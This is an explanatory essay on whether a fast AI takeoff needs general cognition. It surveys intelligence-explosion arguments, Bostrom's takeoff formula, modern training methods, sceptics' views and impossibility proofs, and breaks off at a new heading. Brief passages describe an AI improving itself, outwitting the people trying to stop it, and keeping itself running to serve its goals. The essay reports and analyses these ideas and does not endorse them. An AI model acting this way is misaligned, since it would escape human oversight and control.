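# Does fast AI takeoff require a kind of cognition that does not yet exist?

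## The argument and its terms

In debates about the future of artificial intelligence, "takeoff" is the transition from AI roughly as capable as a human to AI that is far more capable. A takeoff is fast if it takes months or a few years. Most people who expect a fast takeoff worry about it, because governments, companies and safety researchers would have little time to notice and fix problems. A popular reply is that this worry is premature, because a fast takeoff would need a machine that can really think, nobody has built one, and the methods AI companies now use do not lead to one.

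In steps, the argument runs:

1. Fast takeoff requires general cognition, meaning the capacity to work out unfamiliar matters in any domain and to act on them over long periods without outside help.
2. No AI system has general cognition.
3. Current machine learning is not a step toward general cognition.

The usual conclusion is that fast takeoff is remote. The premises concern what a takeoff would require, what existing systems can do, and where the research behind those systems is heading, so a person can accept one and reject another.

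A 2025 post on the blog The Deep Dish makes a version of the whole argument. Its author shared the worry for years before giving it up, and now argues that a true artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do anything a human can) would have its own goals and be creative, in the sense of coming up with new explanations. The author thinks current AI has neither property and that current tinkering brings nobody closer to a system that has both. But the author also considers language models very intelligent, if intelligence is the ability to solve a broad range of problems, and thinks it would be perverse to deny that they understand things. Harsher sceptics accept the second premise, that the required cognition does not yet exist, because they think language models only do pattern reproduction, meaning that they recombine regularities in their training data and should fail on problems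 that depart from those regularities.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the third premise most bluntly. It lists problems that AGI would have to solve, such as planning a task that contains other tasks nested inside it, and holds that large language models have made no progress on any of them. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* expresses the conclusion as a probability, estimating that the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 might be below 1 in 10,000. Sarah Constantin's view in *Why I am Not An AI Doomer* is milder. She expects AGI that pursues goals to be more than ten years away and doubts, among other things, whether current research will give AI adequate world models, which are internal representations of how a domain works, used to predict and plan.

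To get from the premises to a date, a sceptic must also assume something about how long the missing science will take. The Effective Altruism Forum post illustrates the difficulty, because its writer also thinks that progress in basic science is hard to predict, so it could come late or soon. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander disputes this step. He thinks that even if language models can never be AGI and AGI needs a new paradigm, a class of learning algorithms with its own relation between computing power, data and ability, it doesn't follow that AGI is far off, because that depends on how much of a new paradigm it needs.

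### How fast is fast

Writers use "fast takeoff" for very different speeds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term common. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, lists his three categories. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, has only two categories. Slow means gradual improvement over months or years, and fast means days or hours. A two-year takeoff would therefore be moderate for Bostrom, slow for CeSIA, and fast in the sense defined above.

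The wider definition is useful in practice because most legislatures can't pass and enforce a law about something new within two years, so a two-year takeoff would raise many of the same worries as a two-day one. The definition also changes which objections apply. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues against a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, and a reader could find that convincing and still expect a takeoff lasting eighteen months.

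The speed of a takeoff is separate from its continuity. CeSIA points out that a very fast takeoff could still follow a smooth curve that forecasters had predicted, and a slow one could proceed by surprising jumps.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an "intelligence explosion" as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The term refers to the pace of research, while takeoff refers to how far AI advances. An explosion could start while AI still fell short of human ability in many respects, and it could end before AI far exceeded that ability.

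### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans could, including better versions of itself, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good left implicit that this process repeats. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) spells it out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: a first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building AI.

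Good's machine is better than people at everything, so it has general cognition by definition. But the argument uses only the machine's ability to design machines. Much of the later disagreement over the first premise is about whether that ability could exist without the others.

Good also believed that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, or human thought, or both. He thought that something fundamental was missing, much as today's sceptics do. He still considered it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, a forecast included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, but nobody did.

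Bostrom turned the argument into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort, from whatever source, that goes into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. The system's intelligence (I) grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (O) divided by recalcitrance (R), or dI/dt = O/R.

Suppose that a system scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, that its engineers put in 20 units of effort a year, and that each point of improvement takes 2 units. The system gains 10 points a year and reaches 130 after three years. Now suppose that the system also works on its own improvement, and each year contributes as many units of effort as its score at the start of that year. In the first year the total effort is 20 + 100 = 120 units, which adds 60 points and brings the score to 160. The total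 effort rises to 180 units in the second year and 270 in the third, which adds 90 and then 135 points and brings the score to 385. If the effort needed for each point also doubles every year, from 2 units to 4 to 8, the gains are instead about 60, 45 and 28 points. Progress then slows even though the system becomes more intelligent and contributes more effort each year.

Bostrom uses "crossover" to mean the stage at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to illustrate why this stage is harder to reach than it may sound. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, it saves 0.05% of its work time. The product therefore helps Google improve it, but only very slightly. To approach crossover, Google would need products that made its staff better at nearly everything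 they do.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but didn't rule out a slow one. He expected effort to grow as AI neared human level, first because success would attract money and interest, and then because the AI would contribute to the work. He expected recalcitrance to stay level or drop. It might drop sharply if one last insight arrived when everything else was ready, or if a new human-level AI improved itself by quickly reading the whole internet. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* objects that a system would probably have read most of the internet already on its way to human level, and later developments have supported this objection.

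### How developers make a current system

A large language model is a neural network, which can be thought of as a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next piece. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the weights slightly to make that piece more likely. It repeats this across much of the text on the internet. The resulting network can continue almost any document. Developers then train it further on human judgements of its answers, which is how they turned text predictors into chatbots.

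The next stage is reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training software adjusts its weights to favour whatever produced the successful ones, so nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. Chan and colleagues describe this as a way around two limits of human-written data. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are. The method has helped most with maths and coding, where checks are quick and inexpensive. It is unclear how widely it will generalise. In biology, for example, the check may be a slow and noisy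 experiment.

Lastly, developers run the model as an agent. An ordinary computer program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an instruction to use one of the tools. The program carries out the instruction and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next instruction. This cycle sometimes continues for hours.

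A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. As a reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten put it, developers freeze them before release, so the model learns only from data that the developer had. An agent can keep notes and consult them later, but a month of work does not change its network the way a month in a new job changes a person. Many sceptics therefore rank continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience during use, high among the abilities they think AI lacks.

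"Current machine learning" includes pretraining, the reinforcement learning that follows it, and the agents that developers build on top. Someone who shows that predicting text can't produce general cognition has addressed only pretraining, and still needs an argument about reinforcement learning and agents.

### What "requires" can mean

The first premise could mean either that general cognition must exist before a takeoff begins or that it must appear at some point during the takeoff.

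Suppose an AI company speeds up its research by using systems without general cognition to write code, run experiments and sift through ideas. A year and a half later it produces a system that has general cognition and soon far surpasses humans. In this case, AI could not have gone far beyond human level without general cognition, so the premise is true if that capacity may appear during the takeoff, but false if it has to come first. No AI has general cognition today, but that rules out a takeoff starting today only if general cognition has to be there at the start.

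The definition of takeoff starts from "roughly human-level AI". If a system counts as human-level only when it has general cognition, the first premise is true by definition. The dispute is then whether AI without general cognition could set off the intelligence explosion that produces general cognition. According to The Deep Dish, AI will help to design its successors, but until AGI exists it will not leap to something wholly new without a human in the loop. Whether that rules out an explosion depends on how much a few humans in the loop would slow progress. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to cover cases where humans still do almost all of the work.

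One can also reject the premise outright. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* suggested that a machine might only need to be extremely good in one area that civilisation depends on, such as warfare or financial trading, and able to outwit the people who tried to stop it.

### What "a step toward" can mean

The third premise is looser still. People who say that current machine learning is a step toward general cognition may mean any of four things:

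- More of the same will arrive. With enough computing power, data and reinforcement learning, the present methods will produce general cognition. Some readers of The Deep Dish replied along these lines, arguing that developers have so far scaled up reinforcement learning mainly on easy targets like maths and code, and that enough of it would select for agency and creativity too.
- Current systems are a component. The finished system will contain something like a language model, together with parts that nobody has invented yet, perhaps one for continual learning.
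- Current systems are a tool for finding the real thing. They may never have general cognition themselves, but they will help researchers to discover what does. Chan and colleagues include new paradigms among the advances that automated AI research might produce.
- Current systems bring the money, chips and people that will find it. One reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten thought that the AI companies are content to scale up what they have for now, and that if this stopped working they would all turn to research at once and find the new paradigm, if there is one.

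A sceptic can deny the first of these without denying the others. Arguments that language models lack some essential ingredient usually do this, since they concern the models themselves and not what people might do with them or with the money they earn. But such arguments aren't enough to show that fast takeoff is remote. If current systems can find the missing ingredient, or can pay for the people who will, we can infer little about how long that will take from the fact that they lack it now. Some sceptics do address the timing. One reader replying to *Foom and Doom 1*, a post by the researcher Steven Byrnes, saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm in the next five or ten years if language models fail to reach AGI, and observed that neuroscience is already a pretty old field.

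### The positions

Byrnes and some others agree with much of the sceptical argument but still expect a fast takeoff. They think that language models are the wrong kind of system and that the right kind, once someone invents it, will improve very quickly. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues similarly that if language models don't show the dangerous traits that theorists predicted for AGI, that is evidence that they are not on the way to AGI, and the theorists' worries stand. Others think that automating AI research would be enough for a fast takeoff, whatever one calls the cognition involved. Still others think that current systems already have general cognition, perhaps in an uneven form. The table compares these positions on the three premises.

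| Position | Fast takeoff requires general cognition | No AI has it | Current machine learning is not a step toward it | Is fast takeoff remote? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sceptical argument | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Yes |
| A new kind of AI must come first, and would take off fast | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts that more of the same will not arrive; views differ on the other readings | Depends on when someone invents it |
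| Automating AI research is enough | Rejects, or accepts only that it must appear along the way | Can accept | Rejects, at least for current systems as a tool | Not necessarily |
| Current systems already think | Can accept | Rejects | Rejects | Not for lack of cognition |

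## The case that machine learning is not approaching real cognition

Few sceptics deny that AI systems have improved at a great many tasks. Those who think current machine learning is not a step toward general cognition therefore need to explain why so much improvement is only weak evidence of progress toward it. The oldest explanation is that people have read too much into early success in AI before.

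### What early success can show

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused AI optimists of a "first-step fallacy", the mistake of treating early success as assurance that the same approach will reach the goal. In 2012 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, applied the phrase to the history of the field. He compared AI researchers to someone climbing a hill, who has no right to conclude that he will reach the sky if he keeps going, because he may have overlooked a serious problem ahead. Dreyfus thought the researchers of the 1960s had overlooked one. They had unknowingly taken from rationalist philosophy the idea that thought consists of features, rules and representations, and he believed this doomed their programs from the start.

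Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, objected in 1960 that a program could not correctly translate "the box was in the pen" unless it knew that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. He saw no way to give a program all the knowledge of this kind that it would need. He was right about the programs of his day, but language models now handle such sentences easily because they learn this knowledge from text. So a sceptic can be right that a method will fail but wrong about how long the problem will remain unsolved.

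It is a fallacy to assume that early success guarantees eventual success, but early success may still be evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often dead ends start equally well. Imagine 1,000 research methods, of which 200 would eventually lead to general cognition. Suppose 90% of those 200 do well early on, and so do 60% of the 800 dead ends. Then 660 methods do well early and 180 of them lead to general cognition, so early success raises a method's chance of getting there from 20% to about 27%. If only 10% of the dead ends do well early, the chance rises to about 69%.

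Dreyfus's history suggests that dead ends in AI often start well, so early success deserves little weight. But each of the early programs did only a narrow task, and a dead end seems less likely to produce a single system that drafts contracts, writes software and translates Japanese. A sceptic can reply that people have written at length about all of these things, so one would expect a system that reproduces patterns in their writing to be broad.

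Dreyfus also claimed more than pointing out the fallacy justifies. He said there was no reason to think anyone was making progress toward AI, or that AI was even possible. To show that an approach does not lead to AI, one has to identify what prevents it from doing so.

### Explanations and set tasks

Unlike Dreyfus, the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, insists that AGI must be possible. In his essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form, he argues that the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, to emulate any physical object to any level of detail, and that a brain is a physical object. Yet he thought that the field had made no progress in six decades, and wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been.

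Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, takes his diagnosis from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper thought that people learn by guessing and then looking for what is wrong with their guesses, and never by extracting general rules from observations, as most people suppose. Deutsch likewise treats scientific theories as bold conjectures, which evidence can test but cannot supply. One of his examples of human understanding is that apples fall because of the curvature of space-time. No record of falling apples, however long, contains that idea, so somebody had to make it up before anybody could check it.

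Deutsch thinks this ability to create new explanations defines people, whether human or artificial. He therefore thinks that a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas is the wrong sort of machine, and that building one is as futile as trying to cure infections by balancing the body's humours. He wrote this years before ChatGPT, but his description fits current language model training rather well. Pretraining turns recorded human experience into predictions, and reinforcement learning adds the rewards.

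It also follows that getting better at set tasks is not progress toward real cognition. An astronomer could keep improving a model in which the planets move in circles around the Earth, fitting the records more and more closely, without getting any nearer to the idea that the Earth moves. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Deutsch called AI and AGI almost opposites. A program that plays chess or runs a factory is good to the extent that it pursues its objective, whereas a creative person can decide that the objective is a bad one.

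If Deutsch is right, no amount of improvement on benchmarks shows progress towards real cognition, which makes this a much stronger argument than the first-step fallacy. But it relies on the assumption that machine learning can't be progress towards real cognition if the two differ in kind. Powered flight differs in kind from gliding, yet the Wright brothers used gliders to work out how to control an aeroplane. Similarly, a machine that creates explanations might need a great deal of knowledge, a command of language, and a way to test its guesses. Machine learning could supply all of these while still lacking the ability to create explanations.

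Another objection comes from a LessWrong discussion of the essay, also titled *Creative blocks*, in which one reader argued that finding an unprecedented solution must involve some form of search, and that experience with similar problems makes search more efficient. If so, practice at set tasks could improve creativity. A possible reply draws on Deutsch's claim, quoted in the discussion from the full essay, that nobody can specify what distinguishes human brains in the way one specifies other features of a program. A search needs some way to recognise a solution, which is hard to write down in advance for a new kind of explanation.

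Deutsch is much less sceptical about how soon AGI could arrive than his talk of zero progress suggests. He argues that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that AGI needs only one more idea, although it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. The genetic evidence is weaker than it looks, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and part of the difference may be that humans have more of what chimpanzees have. People who believe in scaling up neural networks would say roughly the same. And if one idea is missing, somebody could have it next year. Steven Byrnes, who expects a new kind of AI to take off fast, could easily accept that.

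### Whether training could select for creativity

In his Deep Dish post, Richard Meadows takes his idea of creativity from Deutsch. He asks whether progress in AI research is more like solving enormous optimisation problems or more like Einstein's leap to a new theory, and guesses that it takes both. He expects AI to be superb at optimisation. AI already finds patterns that people can't in areas such as chess and protein folding, where the rules are clear and correct answers can be checked and rewarded. But he thinks it falls below human level when nobody can say in advance what a correct answer looks like.

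Writing is his main example. During training, a model gets feedback on spelling and grammar at nearly every word. To train a model to be the next Hemingway, a developer would have to score long passages by a standard that nobody can define. Human judges can help, but few have wonderful taste, and combining their judgements tends to produce writing that resembles an average of several good writers, without the oddities that make any one of them great.

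The best objection he received was that enough reinforcement learning would select for creativity too. A reader quoted in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* argued that evolution gave people large brains because generally useful abilities helped our ancestors survive, not so that Einstein could discover relativity. Training could favour such abilities because they help with the problems that developers want AI to solve. This is a problem for Deutsch's comparison with balancing the humours, because blind selection has at least once produced a mind that creates explanations.

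Meadows says this is not fundamentally impossible, but he compares it to the pieces of a smashed coffee cup bouncing back onto the desk and fusing together. He wants a reason to expect it, and he thinks the successes of reinforcement learning don't provide one. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could play itself an enormous number of times and learn from a clear result at the end of each game, but almost nothing in ordinary life can be learned that way. He therefore expects a "spiky" frontier, with many tools that are excellent at well-specified jobs but no general intelligence that can take on any problem.

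Mathematicians have proved that for any function there is a neural network that approximates it as closely as one likes. Some people conclude that neural networks must be able to do whatever a brain does, but Ben Chugg, a podcast host whom Meadows quotes, points out that the theorem guarantees only that such a network exists. The network may have to be exponentially large, and a particular training method, with particular data, may never find it.

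This argument is a good reason to doubt that reinforcement learning is bound to produce AGI, but a weaker reason to be confident that it won't. Evolution's feedback was also very sparse, since an animal either reproduced or didn't and got no feedback on each decision. So general abilities can arise without frequent, clear feedback, although evolution had hundreds of millions of years and nobody knows how much of that work a developer would have to repeat.

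Meadows also relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. When he wrote in 2025, agents could complete hour-long tasks about half the time and did worse on messier ones, though he acknowledged that they were improving on those too. The one-hour figure is now out of date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) includes a model with a horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, of at least 16 hours. METR considers its tasks unreliable beyond that length. The weaker performance on messy tasks matters more to Meadows's argument, because he claimed that real problems differ from tidy ones.

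Another reader suggested that a language model could be creative if it generated many ideas with its randomness turned up, criticised them with the randomness turned down, then varied the best ones and repeated the process. This is close to Popper's description of how people learn, by trial and the elimination of error. Meadows thinks it works when the results are easy to check. When they aren't, he thinks a human would have to run experiments in the physical world or choose the good ideas by taste.

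Much of the disagreement is therefore about criticism. In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, someone other than the model writes the test that determines whether an answer is correct. Deutsch thinks a real mind must control its own learning, which presumably includes deciding what counts as an error. Meadows gives little evidence that a model can't learn to do this. He suggests having one language model criticise another's prose and seeing whether the prose gets closer to Virginia Woolf's, which is a fair challenge but a weak experiment.

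He predicts that an AI trained only on material up to the sixteenth century would never invent anything like major and minor keys or the complexity of a fugue, because he thinks current models can only recombine what people like Bach have already made. This would be hard to test fairly, since far less material survives from before 1600 than developers use to train a modern model. Meadows has come to dislike the word "creativity", because he finds it increasingly embarrassing to say that AI lacks it when AI makes better art and music than almost any given person. He now says only that AI lacks the ability to create new explanatory knowledge.

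He also came to find Deutsch's theory less reassuring. It implies that an AGI could not be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, because it could explain to us anything it could understand. But it might think vastly faster. Chugg's co-host argued that a person with a supercomputer already has that advantage, and that any mind would still have to wait for the results of physical experiments. Chugg replied that people do most of their creative thinking in their own heads, at the speed of a brain. Meadows agreed with Chugg, and added that an AGI that had read every book could do a lot of useful thinking before it needed another experiment. He ended up slightly closer to the people he had set out to answer, and most of what he believes is compatible with a fast takeoff after AGI arrives.

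### Agents, causes and goals

Meadows says that current AI lacks agency, and his model of an agent is a living thing. If a person's blood pressure rises too high, the body relaxes the blood vessels until the pressure returns to the expected range, rather than revising its expectations to match. Some biologists and neuroscientists think that all living things work this way, acting on the world to make their predictions come true. They call this active inference. A language model has no blood pressure to regulate, and its mistakes don't harm it. Meadows infers that it can't want anything and can only reflect the goals of the people who design and prompt it.

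Several readers replied that survival instincts don't matter, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running. Meadows agreed, but said that language models would not become agents. He suggested that an agent needs at least a standing reward signal in place of frozen weights, a persistent state, and a way to act on the world. Today's AI agents act through tools, and their notes are a sort of persistent state. They mostly lack the standing reward signal, which is close to continual learning. That gap is serious, but far smaller than the "unbridgeable" chasm he described in his original post, and he calls this part of his case a strong hunch.

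In *Why I am Not An AI Doomer* (April 2023), Sarah Constantin tries to explain what pursuing a goal involves, without relying on a theory of life. She argues that an agent needs a world model. A robot carrying a glass has to represent where the glass is and what will happen if it lets go, not just that the word "glass" often appears near "break".

An agent also has to reason about causes, because choosing an action requires predicting its effects. Correlations are a poor guide to those effects. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain. The simplest way to learn this is to push the needle, but Constantin doubted that companies would pay for robots that learned by acting on the world. Readers replied that a program could intervene in video games as often as needed, at very little cost.

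Constantin's remaining requirement was that a goal should survive a change in how the agent understands the world. A nineteenth-century doctor who came to believe that germs, rather than bad air, caused cholera still wanted the patients to live. A computer's goal may refer only to one way of representing things. She pointed out that a chess engine trained on one format for describing the board generally can't use its knowledge in another. Engineers can easily connect the engine to a second network that reads pictures of a board, but then they have handled the change of format for it. She concluded that nobody knew how to build machines that pursue goals coherently and persistently.

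Deep Dish quotes a passage in which she describes trying all the usual tricks on some gadget, getting nowhere, and then stopping to look at it properly and seeing which part goes behind which. She thought this second kind of thinking was different in quality from trial and error.

In *Rethinking AI*, written about fourteen months later, Constantin withdrew the central claim. (The conferences and funding rounds it mentions date the post to around June 2024.) She no longer doubted that machine-learning models were on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special, and she would now bet that the industry would sooner or later create minds fully intelligent in every sense that we are.

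Her reasons have little to do with cognition. She had thought that nobody would spend serious money on robots trained with AI, but then Figure AI raised $675 million and Skild, another robotics company, reportedly raised nearly $300 million. She had also assumed that departing from the prevailing approach would ruin a researcher's career, so any real advance would have to come from the rare people willing to work for years without support. By 2024 she could see that such people got funding. Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, had co-founded a company to build AGI. She decided that she had underrated markets. Individuals may be lazy and cliquish, but when whoever builds the most powerful technology stands to make a huge amount of money, the groups that succeed will tend to be the effective ones.

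These are good reasons to expect the industry to try whatever might work, but they are not evidence that the models of 2024 had world models, understood causes or had robust goals, and she reports no test of any of the three. A sceptic could accept everything she says about incentives and still believe that language models are a dead end. Accepting it would, however, make it harder to argue that the right approach will take a very long time, since she expects anyone with a halfway credible pitch for that approach to get an adequate chance.

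Constantin kept two of her doubts. She thought that agency was special, that it might include awareness of one's own existence, and that no current model had it. She also thought that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it, so a language model trained only on digital data won't invent molecular nanotechnology. She was willing to bet that no drug will reach clinical trials without some in vitro testing first. The need for physical experiments would slow AI down in medicine and manufacturing, but it would slow AI research much less because AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers.

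### Language models or machine learning

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award, is often cited on the sceptics' side. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested in it was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". He wants to build world models instead, which would let a system plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. A household robot, for instance, could predict that pulling the tablecloth would bring the plates down, and decide not to. He also wants these systems to handle noisy data such as images, video, audio and scientific measurements, which he thinks language-model developers tend to ignore.

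He does not deny that language models are useful. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that there is a market for them, but that they will "absolutely" not take us to human-level intelligence. At a conference in 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he granted that they can pass the bar exam and write code, but said that they are essentially useless with real signals such as video from industrial sensors. He thinks this explains why there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. (He also has a mathematical argument, about errors that accumulate as a model writes.)

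The robots and cars are decent evidence that AI lacks general cognition, which by definition covers any domain. They are weaker evidence about takeoff, because a system that can't load a dishwasher might still be able to write better training software.

LeCun's position is also narrower than the claim that current machine learning is not a step toward general cognition. He is a pioneer of neural networks, and the world models he proposes would still learn from data. He thinks the industry is training its models on the wrong data and to predict the wrong things. In an earlier remark that Fortune (2025) quotes, he said we won't get to human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models), which leaves room for other kinds of machine learning. Developers have also begun to train language models on images and video, so language models are becoming harder to distinguish from world models.

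Sceptics disagree about whether language models lack world models. LeCun and Meadows both expect language models to fall short of general intelligence, and LeCun's reason is that they lack world models. Meadows thinks the models had to learn a good deal about causes and the world to keep getting better at predicting text, which would make LeCun's reason wrong.

LeCun and the heads of the language-model companies have opposing commercial interests in this question. He left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models. In a January interview summarised by NYU (2026), he warned that the industry's focus on language models risks stalling progress towards genuinely intelligent systems. It may well do so, but the money raised by the best-known critic of that focus is also a good example of what changed Constantin's mind.

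Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another prominent critic of language models, thinks neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow explicit rules, as a calculator does when it multiplies two numbers. Neural networks are good at recognising patterns but can fail on problems that a simple rule would solve. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) reject the idea that "scaling is all you need". They argue that large models still struggle to do symbolic reasoning reliably, and that systems combining the two approaches are the most promising path.

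Marcus, too, wants to keep neural networks. At a December 2025 event covered in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he complained that language models lack world models and can't reliably follow even an instruction not to make things up. But he also called them useful and said they lay the foundation for a future with AGI. He denies that more of the same will be enough, which is compatible with current systems being a component of the one that eventually achieves AGI.

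In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), Marcus also argues that the major AI companies have quietly begun to add the missing component, symbolic methods, as in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, while publicly maintaining that scaling is enough. A model that writes and runs a short program to do a calculation, for example, already relies on a symbolic system for the exact reasoning. If Marcus is right, the companies deserve less credit for their theory, but they may be closer to general cognition than a critic of pure language models would suggest.

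## Mathematical arguments against reaching cognition by training on data

LeCun and Marcus both expect some kind of machine learning to help produce the missing cognition. A proof that no learning method could produce it would be a far stronger objection, because it would hold regardless of spending or progress on benchmarks. A few researchers claim to have such a proof, or at least a calculation that comes close to one.

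### Learning human behaviour from samples

The most ambitious claim is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), where van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that creating human-level cognition by machine learning is intractable. A problem is intractable if the computation it requires grows so fast with the problem's size that no realistic amount of computing power can solve large instances. For example, if each extra bit in a problem's description doubles the computation, 100 extra bits multiply it by about 10^30.

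They don't deny that thinking is a kind of computation. They even grant that some algorithm behaves like a person, since people do. What they deny is that anyone can find it by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. From these samples, Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

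Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Let s be a situation, B_s the set of things a person might do in it, and B the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, so if people might do 2 things out of 10, it is 20%. The program has to beat that chance by a margin ε(n), where n is the length of the situation's description. The margin can be tiny and can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Ingenia's probability of success can also be below 1, as long as it obeys the same rule.

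The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies samples of questions with yes-or-no answers, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. This sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable, given the standard assumption that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution. Van Rooij's team argues that a fast learner would make it easy:

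1. Give the learner samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

If no short program can predict the answers, no program will pass the test. If one can, a good learner will soon produce a program that passes. A fast learner would therefore let us tell these two cases apart quickly, but that problem has no fast solution, so a fast learner can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations.

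The trouble is in the proof's first step, because samples from Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including patterns no person would produce. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a method might learn well from human behaviour and still fail on these patterns. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, a record of people's chess moves has to reflect the rules of chess. The proof shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

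Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out too much. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and prove that no computer can learn to classify the photographs. Neural networks have done that since 2012. One could even prove that no computer can learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. Language models are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. If the situation is a passage of text and the behaviour is the next word, random guessing would almost never produce a word that a person might write, but language models do so nearly all the time. On text, at least, they meet the very low standard that the theorem was supposed to show was unreachable.

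The original paper argues that Ingenia's problem is easier than a real engineer's, because real data are noisy and incomplete, so the real problem must be at least as hard. But the proof also makes the problem harder in one way, by requiring a learner that copes with arbitrary data. Blanc, Koch and colleagues describe learning tasks that need exponentially many samples if the data can come from anywhere, but that a computer can learn in polynomial time if the data come from a source it can sample efficiently. This doesn't refute the theorem, because Ingenia's data already come from such a source, but it shows that a hardness result for a wide class of data may not hold for a narrower one.

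Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes unlearnable patterns because people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper. For example, a person could encrypt messages with a secret key, and neither a model nor another person could learn to predict the output. Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would need to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour matters to people, and would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. He doesn't claim to have shown that learning human cognition is tractable.

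The theorem might also rule out human learning, since Ingenia may use any method, and a child's learning is one method for turning observations of people into human-like behaviour. A defender of the theorem can correctly reply that a child doesn't search through all possible programs, because evolution has supplied a brain predisposed to find the right ones. But anyone who says this accepts Guerzhoy's point about inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some solutions over others. A learner with a suitable bias can succeed where a blind search would fail, and nobody has proved that engineers can't find such a bias.

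Evolution is a harder comparison, because it produced human cognition without having to match samples of human behaviour. It only had to produce something that survived. A defender of the theorem can therefore consistently say that evolution never had to solve Ingenia's problem. But AI developers needn't solve it either, because a fast takeoff requires a very capable system, which might behave nothing like a person. The argument that language models are poor models of the human mind may well be right, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

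### Training on one's own output

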